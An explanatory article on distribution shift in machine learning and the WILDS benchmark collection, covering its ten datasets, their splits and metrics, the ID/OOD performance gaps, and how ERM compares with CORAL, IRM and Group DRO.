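# Benchmark Collections of Real-World Distribution Shifts

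## What a distribution shift is and how a benchmark measures it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data on which people later test or use it. Most of these models learn from labelled examples, each of which pairs an input x (a photograph, a review, a patient's record) with a label y (a species, a star rating, a diagnosis). The probability distribution P(x, y) describes how often each possible pair occurs. Textbook methods assume that this distribution stays the same between training and use, but often it changes. For example, spammers change their messages after a filter is finished, or a company wants to sell recognition software written for its own cameras to owners of other cameras.

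*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) collects the early research on distribution shift. A benchmark for distribution shift consists of fixed training and test sets, which differ in some known respect such as hospital, camera or year, and a rule for scoring the model's predictions.

### A tumour detector at a new hospital

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets of this kind. One contains microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. Each input is a 96-by-96-pixel square cut from a slide, and the label records whether the square contains tumour tissue. The model trains on squares from some of the hospitals and is tested on squares from a hospital not included in the training data.

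A standard model classified 93.2% of unseen squares from the training hospitals correctly, but only 70.3% of squares from the new hospital. Half of the squares contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Both accuracies are averages over repeated training runs that varied considerably (standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points), so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The most likely cause is that laboratories stain and scan their slides differently. Earlier work on similar images suggests that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals.

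The 93.2% figure is the in-distribution (ID) accuracy, because the test conditions match those of training, and the 70.3% figure is the out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. A domain is a group of data points with a common origin, so each hospital here is one domain.

### Domains as parts of a mixture

Koh and colleagues attach a third item to every example, its domain d, and give each domain a distribution $P_d$ of its own. The training data and the test data are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

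$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_{\text{train}}(d)\,P_d, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_{\text{test}}(d)\,P_d$$

The weights q are shares that add up to 1. If $q_{\text{train}}(A) = 0.9$, nine in ten training examples come from hospital A. Only the weights change between training and test, while each $P_d$ stays fixed, so a hospital that buys a new scanner becomes a new domain. Amos Storkey described this idea earlier, in his chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, as "source component shift", in which the strength of the contributing components changes.

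Two settings follow from the question of which weights are zero.

In domain generalization, no test domain appears in training. If $D_{\text{train}}$ and $D_{\text{test}}$ are the sets of domains with positive weight in training and test, then $D_{\text{train}} \cap D_{\text{test}} = \emptyset$. The tumour detector is an example. The usual aim is a low average error on the test distribution. The formula allows the distribution of an unseen hospital to differ in any way from those of the training hospitals, so the task is feasible only if the domains resemble each other, and benchmark builders choose domains that do.

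In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, $D_{\text{test}} \subseteq D_{\text{train}}$, but the proportions differ. For example, a classifier of online comments may have to work on comments that mention a given religion even though few of its training comments do. The usual aim is to minimize the largest error over the test domains.

The two settings are not sharply separated. A test domain may occur so rarely in training that it is effectively absent, and some datasets combine both settings. For example, Koh and colleagues split a set of satellite images so that the test years do not appear in training but the world regions do.

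### Changes in inputs, in labels and in the relation between them

The mixture records where the data come from. To describe what changes about them, researchers split the joint distribution into factors, which they can do in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Covariate shift, or X-shift, is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Storkey's example is a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk associated with a given habit. A model that had captured this relation exactly would still be correct after the ban. Real models only approximate it, and training makes them fit best where the training data lie. Storkey illustrates this with a straight line fitted to curved data. The line that fits best overall can fit poorly in the region the test data come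 from.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates the problem with medical diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms. Suppose that 80% of people with pneumonia cough, as do 10% of everyone else. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), about 7%. In an epidemic in which 10% of patients have it, that probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), about 47%. A model that learnt P(y | x) before the epidemic would still predict about 7%, even though the symptoms of the disease have not changed.

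Y|X-shift, which many authors call concept shift, is a change in P(y | x). In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then tested them on records from Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points, and they attributed 89% of the fall to Y|X-shift. The records omit the job market and cost of living, which differ between the two places, so people with the same recorded attributes have different odds of a high income in each. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect such shifts to be less common in images, because people label a picture by looking at it, so the input already contains nearly everything that determines the label.

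As the pneumonia example shows, the types overlap, because a label shift generally changes P(y | x) as well. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, avoid the overlap by classifying problems by causal direction. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which the inputs determine the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift (their "prior probability shift") for problems in which the label produces the inputs. They wrote partly out of frustration with inconsistent terminology. Of the definitions of covariate shift they collected, several required P(y | x) to stay constant and one required it to change. They also set aside the case in which both factors change at once, because they considered it rarer than the others and too hard to solve at the time. Liu and colleagues, by contrast,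 hold that real shifts contain both kinds of change.

How do the types relate to the mixture? The relation of label to input in the test data is

$$P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_d q_{\text{test}}(d)\,P_d(x)\,P_d(y \mid x)}{\sum_d q_{\text{test}}(d)\,P_d(x)}$$

If P(y | x) is the same in every domain, it factors out of the sum over domains and the remaining terms cancel, so changing the domain weights can cause only covariate shift. If the same input has different labels in two domains, changing their weights will generally change P(y | x) too. Domain generalization and subpopulation shift therefore specify which domains occur in training and test, and either can involve any type of change in the distribution.

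The usual measure of Y|X-shift is not always well defined, as Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. It averages the difference between the training relation and the test relation over the inputs of one of the two distributions. If an input can occur in the test data but never in training, the training relation has no definite value there, so the average can take any value. Liu and colleagues avoid this by comparing the two relations only on inputs that are reasonably likely in both distributions, and their 89% depends on that choice. Chen and Xia instead pair each training input with nearby test inputs, using optimal transport (a method that moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement), and average the difference in labels over the pairs. Their measure is well defined even when the distributions don't overlap, but it depends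 on how nearness is defined, and there is no single obvious definition for photographs or stained slides.

### Training on the average and scoring by the worst group

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Out of all settings θ of the model f, ERM selects the one with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

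The loss ℓ increases as the prediction gets worse. Each domain affects the result in proportion to its share of the training examples, because the formula does not include domains.

Average accuracy, the share of test examples that the model gets right, also depends on the weights. It is the sum over domains of $q_{\text{test}}(d)$ times the accuracy in domain d. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time at hospital A and 70% at hospital B. If A supplies 90% of the test data, the average is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. If each hospital supplies half, the average is 82.5%, ten points lower, even though the model and its accuracy at each hospital are the same.

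Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 70% in both cases. Average accuracy is therefore at least 70% for any mix of A and B, because a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest term. This bound applies only to the listed groups, so accuracy at a third hospital could be lower.

Now suppose that a second model gives up two points at A and gains ten at B:

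| Model | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Average, weights 0.9/0.1 | Average, weights 0.5/0.5 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 70% |
| Second | 93% | 80% | 91.7% | 86.5% | 80% |

If the loss counted errors, ERM on data with weights 0.9/0.1 would choose the first model, and would switch to the second only if B supplied more than a sixth of the training data. Ordinary training can therefore produce a model that does poorly on a small group even when a model that does better on that group is available. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy. With 100 test examples from B, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the minimum over many small groups tends to be too low by chance.

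Rare labels cause the same problem as rare domains. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 wildlife photographs show cows and 50 show elephants. A model that always answers "cow" has 95% accuracy. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "cow" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of actual cows that it finds). The score is 0.97 for cows and 0 for elephants. Macro F1 averages the class scores with equal weight, which gives 0.49. Koh and colleagues score their camera-trap dataset with macro F1 because ecologists most need to count rare and endangered species correctly.

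Whatever the metric, the effect of a shift is measured as the gap between ID and OOD performance, but that gap can also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two test sets. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat heads are harder to detect. A detector trained in Europe may do badly in North America partly because the North American task is harder for any model. Holding the test data fixed and changing only the training data removes this problem, but it requires many labelled examples from the test domains. Koh and colleagues make such comparisons where they have the data. For the tumour detector, the 93.2% was measured on the training hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point gap may arise because the test hospital's images are harder to classify.

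### Natural and synthetic shifts

All the shifts described so far are natural, meaning that they exist in data as people collected them. Researchers create synthetic shifts by altering data or combining it artificially. ImageNet-C adds noise and other corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, the standard large collection for object recognition. Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits. Other datasets pair sources that no application would pair, such as cartoons for training and photographs for testing. With synthetic shifts, researchers know what has changed and can vary it alone, but a model that withstands artificial changes may still fail on natural ones.

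Koh and colleagues trace datasets of natural shifts back to part-of-speech tagging in 1993, followed by sentiment analysis in 2007 and object recognition in 2010. These early datasets fell out of wide use, partly because they were much smaller than modern ones, and many later papers tested their methods on synthetic shifts in object recognition. By 2018 researchers had also reported failures in real use, including animal classifiers that did poorly on images from new camera traps and standard models that did poorly on under-represented demographic groups. Large datasets that recorded the origin of every example were also appearing, and nine of the ten sources from which Koh and colleagues built their collection date from 2018 to 2021. The availability of these datasets probably explains the wave of natural-shift benchmarks around 2019–2021 as much as dissatisfaction with synthetic shifts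 such as coloured digits does.

Even collections of natural shifts include only some of the shifts that occur, however. In *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, the slides for the WILDS conference talk, David, Kundaje and colleagues list medical shifts between hospitals and over time among those for which suitable datasets were hard to find, because label definitions and clinical procedures had also changed. Liu and colleagues later objected that existing benchmarks concentrate on covariate shift, and that findings from them can fail when the relationship between input and label changes.

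## WILDS: ten datasets split by camera, hospital, user, region and year

Koh and colleagues built WILDS from existing datasets collected by specialists in ecology, pathology, drug discovery and other fields. They worked with these specialists to choose datasets that met three criteria.

1. **A performance drop.** The split between training and test data has to make a standard model much worse. "Standard" means ERM on an ordinary neural network of the time, such as ResNet for images or DistilBERT for text, so the criterion reflects what hurt models of about 2020.
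2. **Real-world relevance.** The split and the metric have to match a situation that practitioners face.
3. **Potential leverage.** The training data have to come from several domains, with the domain of each example on record. For example, a method that has slides from several hospitals to work with could make a model less sensitive to differences in staining.

### How realistic is a benchmark?

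For the second criterion, Koh and colleagues separately judge a benchmark's data, its task and metric, and its split. Each can be realistic or unrealistic regardless of the others.

Data are realistic for an application if that application would plausibly have them. Images from the newest medical scanners are realistic for a well-equipped hospital but not for a clinic with older machines. The same goes for domain labels. A hospital knows which patients are its own, while a company may know the demographic group of only some of its users.

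Tasks vary in how realistic they are. Conservationists ultimately want to know how many animals of each species live in an area. Identifying the species in each photograph is a simpler task that ecologists still find useful, so Koh and colleagues count it as less realistic but relevant. The metric also has to fit the application, as macro F1 does where rare species matter most.

A split is realistic if someone could end up with that training and test data in practice. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and testing it at night is unrealistic, because anyone building such a detector would also collect photographs at night. By this standard, most earlier object recognition benchmarks have realistic data (ordinary photographs) but often unrealistic shifts.

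The same reasoning determines whether a dataset becomes a domain generalization or a subpopulation shift problem. Domain generalization suits domains that are time periods, domains where data is expensive to collect (patients from another hospital, household surveys in another country) and domains that keep appearing, such as new users or new cameras. Subpopulation shift suits demographic groups, which are usually rare in the training data but not absent.

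The framework produces no score and depends on the judgement of the people who apply it. For example, the tumour dataset assumes that a new hospital has no labelled slides of its own. A hospital that could label a few hundred slides before using the detector would face an easier problem, and the benchmark's result would matter less to it.

### The ten datasets

| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain | Number of domains | Examples | Metric | Shift |
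|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera-trap photo | Animal species (182) | Camera | 323 | 203,029 | Macro F1 | Domain generalization |
| Camelyon17 | Square of a tissue slide | Tumour or not | Hospital | 5 | 455,954 | Average accuracy | Domain generalization |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Genetic treatment (1,139) | Experimental batch | 51 | 125,510 | Average accuracy | Domain generalization |
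| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule as a graph | Results of 128 lab tests | Scaffold (structural family) | 120,084 | 437,929 | Average precision, averaged over tests | Domain generalization |
| GlobalWheat | Photo of a wheat field | Boxes around wheat heads | Imaging session | 47 | 6,515 | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions | Domain generalization |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned | 16 | 448,000 | Worst-group accuracy | Subpopulation shift |
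| FMoW | Satellite image | Land use (62) | Year and region | 16 × 5 | 523,846 | Accuracy in the worst region | Both |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Asset wealth index | Country, urban or rural | 23 × 2 | 19,669 | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | Both |
| Amazon | Product review | Stars (1 to 5) | User | 2,586 (see below) | 539,502 | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of users | Both |
| Py150 | Python code | Next token | Code repository | 8,421 | 150,000 | Accuracy on class and method names | Both |

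Domains in WILDS differ widely in size and in how they are defined. Camelyon17 has about 91,000 examples per hospital, whereas OGB-MolPCBA has fewer than four molecules per scaffold on average. CivilComments has 16 domains, one for each combination of the eight identities with a toxic or non-toxic label.

The number of users in the Amazon dataset is uncertain. Koh and colleagues give 2,586 for the whole dataset in their overview but 5,008 for the training set alone in their text. The software package stores a reviewer ID with every review, so anyone can count the users.

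Some sources also describe two other splits loosely. A 2021 Stanford AI Lab blog post dates the FMoW test images "after 2016", although the test set includes 2016. According to the WILDS website, the wheat images for training and testing come from different continents, while Koh and colleagues claim only that they come from different countries.

### Photographs from new cameras

iWildCam contains photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when heat or movement triggers them. Dividing the photographs at random would put pictures from the same camera in both the training and the test set. These pictures share a location, a background and a camera angle. If one camera photographs mostly zebras, a model could learn to answer "zebra" whenever it recognizes the background, and a random split would reward it for this.

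Koh and colleagues therefore assign each camera at random to the training, validation or test set, so no two sets share a camera. More than 200 of the 323 cameras are in the training set. Developers use the validation set to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. Koh and colleagues also set aside some photographs from the training cameras to measure ID performance.

The new cameras differ in background and lighting, and species appear at them in different proportions, so there is label shift as well. The score is macro F1 over the 182 species.

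iWildCam has fewer than 125 cameras left for validation and test together. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) reports only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on the dataset, probably because each set has so few cameras that its mix of species and backgrounds depends heavily on which ones were randomly assigned to it. The model with the best validation score may therefore not be the one that does best on the test cameras.

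### Slides from a new hospital

The tumour dataset, Camelyon17, has only five domains, each a hospital. The test data come from one hospital and the validation data from at least one other, so at most three remain for training.

The label covers only the central 32-by-32 region of each 96-by-96 square, so a square with tumour tissue only near its edge counts as normal. The surrounding tissue serves as context. Average accuracy is a reasonable score because the two classes are balanced.

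The hospital split is realistic because developers train medical models at a few hospitals and then offer them to others. The task is less realistic, since a pathologist does not receive equal numbers of tumour and normal squares. The task in the original Camelyon17 challenge, which supplied the slides, extended to classifying the lymph nodes of whole patients.

Because there is only one test hospital, the result also depends on which hospital it is. Koh and colleagues warn developers against fitting their methods to that hospital. Accuracy there also varies so much between training runs that they average ten runs instead of their usual three. The WILDS package page advises against developing a method on this dataset alone, even though it is one of the fastest to train on.

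### Comments that mention an identity

CivilComments contains comments that readers posted under online articles, and the task is to detect the toxic ones. Toxicity classifiers often learn to associate some groups with toxicity, and then flag harmless comments that mention them.

The training and test comments come from different articles, but every identity appears in both sets, which makes this a subpopulation shift. Eight yes-or-no entries record whether each comment mentions male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religious, Black or White identities. A training method may use these entries, but at test time the model receives only the comment's text.

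Scoring works as follows:

1. Take all test comments that mention one identity.
2. Among the toxic ones, compute the share that the model flags (the true positive rate).
3. Among the others, compute the share that the model leaves alone (the true negative rate).
4. Repeat this for all eight identities and report the lowest of the sixteen rates.

Suppose a model flags every comment that mentions Muslims. Its true positive rate for that group is 100%, but its true negative rate is 0%, so its score is 0% even if it classifies all other comments correctly. Average accuracy would hardly show the problem if few comments mentioned Muslims.

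The eight identity groups overlap. One comment, which asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing, counts in both groups. A comment that mentions no identity counts in none, so it affects the average but not the worst-group score. Koh and colleagues note that the groups therefore deviate slightly from their framework, which treats data as a mixture of separate domains.

### Satellite images from later years

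In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model classifies each satellite image as one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a school. The images cover 16 years and five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania.

The training images date from 2002 to 2012, the validation images from 2013 to 2015, and the test images from 2016 and 2017. This part of the problem is domain generalization.

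The shift across regions is a subpopulation shift, and the regions have very unequal shares of the data. Africa, for example, has far fewer images than the Americas. The score is the model's accuracy in its worst region, so a model has to do well on later images in every region to score well.

Koh and colleagues found that accuracy differs between regions only when the test images come from later years, so testing on regions alone would have missed the problem. However, three full years separate the last training images from the first test images, so an organization that retrained its model every year would face a smaller change.

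### What the other six datasets measure

The remaining datasets need less explanation, but several have unusual scores.

In RxRx1, biologists treated cells in one of 1,138 ways, or not at all, and the model has to identify the treatment from a microscope image. Small differences in temperature, humidity and chemical concentration make each batch of experiments look slightly different. Each of the 33 training batches contains one sample of every class. This makes the shift one of the cleaner ones in WILDS, since the batches differ in how the cells look but not in how often each treatment appears.

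OGB-MolPCBA tests whether a model can predict the biological activity of molecules whose basic structure is new to it. The score is the mean average precision over 128 laboratory tests, where average precision measures how well the model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. Many molecules lack results for some tests. Koh and colleagues took the dataset and its split unchanged from an earlier collection, the Open Graph Benchmark.

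For GlobalWheat, the model draws a box around each wheat head. A box counts as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with a true box, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The training images come from 18 imaging sessions in five countries. Koh and colleagues average the accuracy over sessions so that a session with many photographs doesn't dominate.

Much of the developing world lacks household surveys. PovertyMap trains a model to predict wealth from satellite images of countries that have them, then tests it on countries it has not seen. The score is the lower of two correlations between predicted and surveyed wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. A model that could only tell cities from villages might reach a fair correlation overall, since cities tend to be richer, but would do badly within each type of area.

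The test reviews in the Amazon dataset come from users who are absent from training. Koh and colleagues compute the accuracy for each user and report the 10th percentile, so about nine in ten users get a higher accuracy. The lowest accuracy among so many users would depend more on chance than on the model.

Py150 tests code completion, in which a model suggests the next piece of a program. The training code comes from over 5,300 repositories and the test code from different ones. Only class and method names count towards the score, because programmers most often want suggestions for these.

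### The datasets left out

Koh and colleagues also tested shifts that they did not include, and they describe five cases. For three of them the losses were small:

- **BDD100K**, a collection of driving videos. The model had to list which types of object appear in an image. Koh and colleagues found no substantial drop between users, locations, weather conditions or times.
- **Amazon reviews under other splits.** They tried splitting the reviews by product category and by time instead of by user.
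- **Yelp reviews**, split by user and by time. Many of the splits on Amazon and Yelp caused only modest drops.

The BDD100K result applies to one task. Other researchers found that models for locating or outlining objects do perform worse under such shifts on the same dataset. Koh and colleagues suspect that these tasks are more sensitive because they are harder. The choice of split also matters, since WILDS includes the Amazon reviews with one split but leaves out other splits of the same reviews. Whether a shift causes a drop therefore depends on the data, the task, the split and the metric.

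The other two cases did show large differences in performance. One uses records of New York's "stop-and-frisk" policy, under which police stopped pedestrians they suspected of carrying weapons. The model predicts whether the person had one. Its performance varied widely by race and location, but distribution shift did not explain this, because training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help. These groups were not rare either, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians account for more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. They say they oppose the policy and any version of it that uses machine learning.

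The last case comes from ENCODE-DREAM, a public challenge to predict where regulatory proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell. The same DNA sequence can bind a protein in one cell type and not in another, which resembles Y|X-shift, although the model also receives a measurement of the cell's state. Koh and colleagues looked at two proteins and 14 binding maps and generally found a gap between ID and OOD performance. But they left the dataset out because no model they trained worked on all the cell types at once, even with all of them in the training data, and because some splits were much harder than others regardless of the training data.

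The stop-and-frisk result raises a question about CivilComments and Amazon, two datasets that WILDS includes. Koh and colleagues measure the drop on both by comparing average accuracy with accuracy on the worst groups, because many groups are too small to train on separately. They can't check, as they did for stop-and-frisk, whether the weak groups would remain weak after more training on them. Some of the recorded drop may come from comments or reviews that are harder to classify. This is a serious possibility for Amazon, where accuracy at the 10th percentile is about the same for users in the training data as for new ones.

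### What the selection means

WILDS shows that natural shifts can seriously reduce model performance in many fields, but not how often they do. Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a performance drop. The ten datasets in WILDS and the five cases outside it can't be used to estimate a rate either, because they aren't a random sample of applications. The specialists who supplied the data had often already been struggling with distribution shifts. The average drop in WILDS is therefore not a reliable estimate of the drop to expect when a model moves to a new hospital or a new year.

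The selection also excludes some shifts that may be worse. The leverage criterion rules out changes that no training data could prepare a model for, such as an abrupt change in a clinical procedure. Other shifts are missing because the data are not public, such as the training data of commercial speech recognizers, which make more errors for Black speakers than for White speakers. Privacy rules restrict medical and educational records. Koh and colleagues also left out cases in which the model itself changes the data, as when a recommendation system influences what people click on or fraudsters adapt to a detector. It is therefore unknown whether shifts in general are milder or more harmful than those in WILDS.

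Selecting datasets where the shift lowers accuracy makes sense for comparing training methods, since a method can't recover accuracy that was never lost. The selection is less useful for checking whether a method does harm where ordinary training already works. That would also require datasets like BDD100K, where the shift makes little difference.

### Versions and maintenance

Sagawa announced the first version, with seven datasets, on 14 December 2020 (*WILDS v1.0 Release*). The collection had grown to ten by the 2021 conference paper. Version 2.0, described by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2022), added unlabelled data to eight datasets. The labelled data and metrics stayed the same, so researchers can still compare older scores with newer ones.

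The current WILDS package is version 2.0.1, and the team has moved most of the data to Hugging Face with the same contents and splits. Training the default model once takes 2 to 15 hours on one NVIDIA V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

The package page now carries a notice that the leaderboard is "no longer actively maintained", although the team's website still describes the project as under active development. A copy of the code repository's page from April 2025, kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, shows that the code was last changed on 26 January 2024. That copy still invites submissions to the leaderboard, so the team must have publicly stopped maintaining it after April 2025. Anyone looking for the best current scores has to collect them from individual papers.

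## How much accuracy the WILDS shifts cost, and whether training methods recover it

The size of a performance drop depends on the ID score used as the baseline. The most convenient ID score comes from held-out examples of the training domains, but a drop from that score also includes any difference in difficulty between the ID and OOD test sets.

On GlobalWheat, the estimated effect of the shift depends on the comparison used. Sagawa and colleagues measured 77.8% accuracy on images from the training sessions and 50.5% on images from the test sessions, a drop of 27 points. Koh and colleagues instead added some labelled images from the test sessions to the training data and scored the new detector on the remaining test images. It reached 63.3%, against 49.6% for a detector trained without images from those sessions. Both detectors were scored on the same images, so harder wheat can't explain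 the 13.7-point difference. Roughly half of the 27-point drop may therefore be unrelated to the shift. The shift's true effect could still be somewhat above 13.7 points, because the detector trained on images from both sets of sessions had to fit both kinds of field and saw only a limited number of images from the new ones.

### Five ways to measure ID performance

| Comparison | Training data | Evaluation data |
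|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test distribution | Test distribution |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test distributions | Test distribution |
| Train-to-train | Training distribution | Held-out part of the training distribution |
| Average | Training distribution | All groups together, instead of the worst one |
| Random split | Shuffled mixture of both | Shuffled mixture of both |

The test-to-test comparison isolates the shift best, but a fair version needs as many labelled examples from the test domains as the ordinary training set has, and no WILDS dataset has that many. The mixed-to-test comparison, used for wheat, keeps the evaluation data fixed too, needs far fewer new labels, and shows whether one model can fit both distributions.

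The train-to-train comparison does not control for differences in difficulty between the training and test data. Koh and colleagues accept it for iWildCam and Py150, where they randomly assigned many cameras and repositories to training and test, so neither set should be harder overall. The average comparison, which they use for CivilComments and Amazon, also does not control for difficulty. For OGB-MolPCBA, they follow the Open Graph Benchmark and use a random split, which changes both the training and evaluation data.

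These are the scores that Koh and colleagues published in 2021 for models trained with ERM, each in the metric of its dataset:

| Dataset | ID comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
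| CivilComments | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The gaps in these rows do not show which shifts are most severe, because the metrics and comparisons differ between rows. CivilComments has the largest gap partly because its OOD score is the lowest of sixteen rates, which would be below the average even if the data had not changed. The FMoW gap would be about 25 points instead of 16 under the train-to-train comparison, because the model reached 57.4% in its worst region on images from the training years.

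For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues also ran a small mixed-to-test comparison. They moved one of the ten slides from the test hospital into the training set and scored the model on the other nine. The added slide made up less than 2% of the training squares, but accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The shift therefore accounts for at least about half of the drop at the new hospital. The remaining drop of about ten points could come from harder images or from the small amount of training data from that hospital. In practice, a hospital that had a pathologist label one slide could recover more accuracy than most of the training methods described below.

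### Variation between training runs

The 70.3% accuracy on Camelyon17 is the average of ten training runs that differ only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The standard deviation across runs is 6.4 points, so one run might score 64% and the next 77%. At the validation hospital, the average is 84.9% and the standard deviation is only 3.1 points. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive.

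Such variation can make a useless method look good. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs and a researcher trains each three times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 5 points. A lead of less than about 10 points could therefore be luck. With ten runs each, that threshold falls to about 6 points, which is why Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on this dataset. Some runs do well at every hospital, but researchers can't identify them from the training and validation data.

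Camelyon17's standard deviation is unusually large. Excluding Amazon and CivilComments, whose OOD scores depend on small groups, the standard deviations in the table average 2.6 points for OOD scores and 2.0 for ID scores. FMoW's is 1.3 points, so a gain of a few points there is stronger evidence of improvement than the same gain on Camelyon17.

### CORAL, IRM and Group DRO

Koh and colleagues compared ERM, which ignores domain labels, with three methods that use them. Let $R_d(\theta)$ be the average loss on training domain d of a model with parameters θ, and let D be the number of training domains.

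CORAL (correlation alignment) tries to make the domains look alike inside the network. Before a network gives its answer, it turns each input into a list of numbers called features. CORAL computes the mean $\mu_d$ and the covariance matrix $C_d$ of the features in each domain and penalizes differences between domains. Apart from scaling constants, it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_d R_d(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{d<d'} \Big( \lVert \mu_d - \mu_{d'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_d - C_{d'} \rVert_F^2 \Big)$$

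The weight λ determines how strongly the penalty affects training. If one hospital's slides are more purple than another's, features that record colour have different means in the two hospitals, and the penalty pushes the network to drop them.

IRM (invariant risk minimization) tolerates features that differ in frequency but penalizes features whose relation to the label changes. Suppose that 80% of purple squares contain tumour at one hospital and 60% at another. The best use of colour then differs between the hospitals, and IRM discourages the network from relying on it. The usual version multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures how much each domain's loss would change if w changed slightly:

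$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_d \Big( R_d(\theta) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R_d(w \cdot f_\theta)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

The penalty is zero only if no domain could reduce its loss by a small change in the scale of the output.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss of the worst domain:

$$\min_\theta \max_d R_d(\theta)$$

In practice it keeps a weight for each domain and increases the weights of domains with a high loss during training. In the earlier example of hospitals A and B, the second model, which is slightly weaker at A but stronger at B, would do better on the Group DRO objective even if nearly all the data came from A.

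| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
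| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

(The ERM score for GlobalWheat differs from the earlier 49.6 because the mixed-to-test comparison required a slightly different test set.)

The methods clearly beat ERM only on CivilComments. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 56.0% to 70.0%, still 22 points below ERM's average accuracy. The worst group is small, and Group DRO gives it more weight. CORAL and IRM improved for the same reason, because Koh and colleagues sampled training examples equally from each domain when they ran these methods. The CORAL and IRM penalties probably contributed little, since Sagawa and colleagues later reached 66.6%, about the same as those two methods, by training ERM on a balance of toxic and non-toxic comments.

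Extra weight can't help in the same way when the test domain is missing from the training data, because reweighting three training hospitals gives no weight to a fourth. At most, the model may learn something from the hardest training hospital that also helps at the new one.

The table is good evidence that these methods don't work off the shelf, but weaker evidence that they can't work. Researchers designed CORAL for settings with unlabelled test data and Group DRO for subpopulation shifts, so most of the WILDS datasets fall outside their intended use. Koh and colleagues also chose the learning rate and similar settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods, tuning only the penalty weights of CORAL and IRM. This favours ERM. IRM's very low score on iWildCam may come from a bias in estimating its penalty from small domains.

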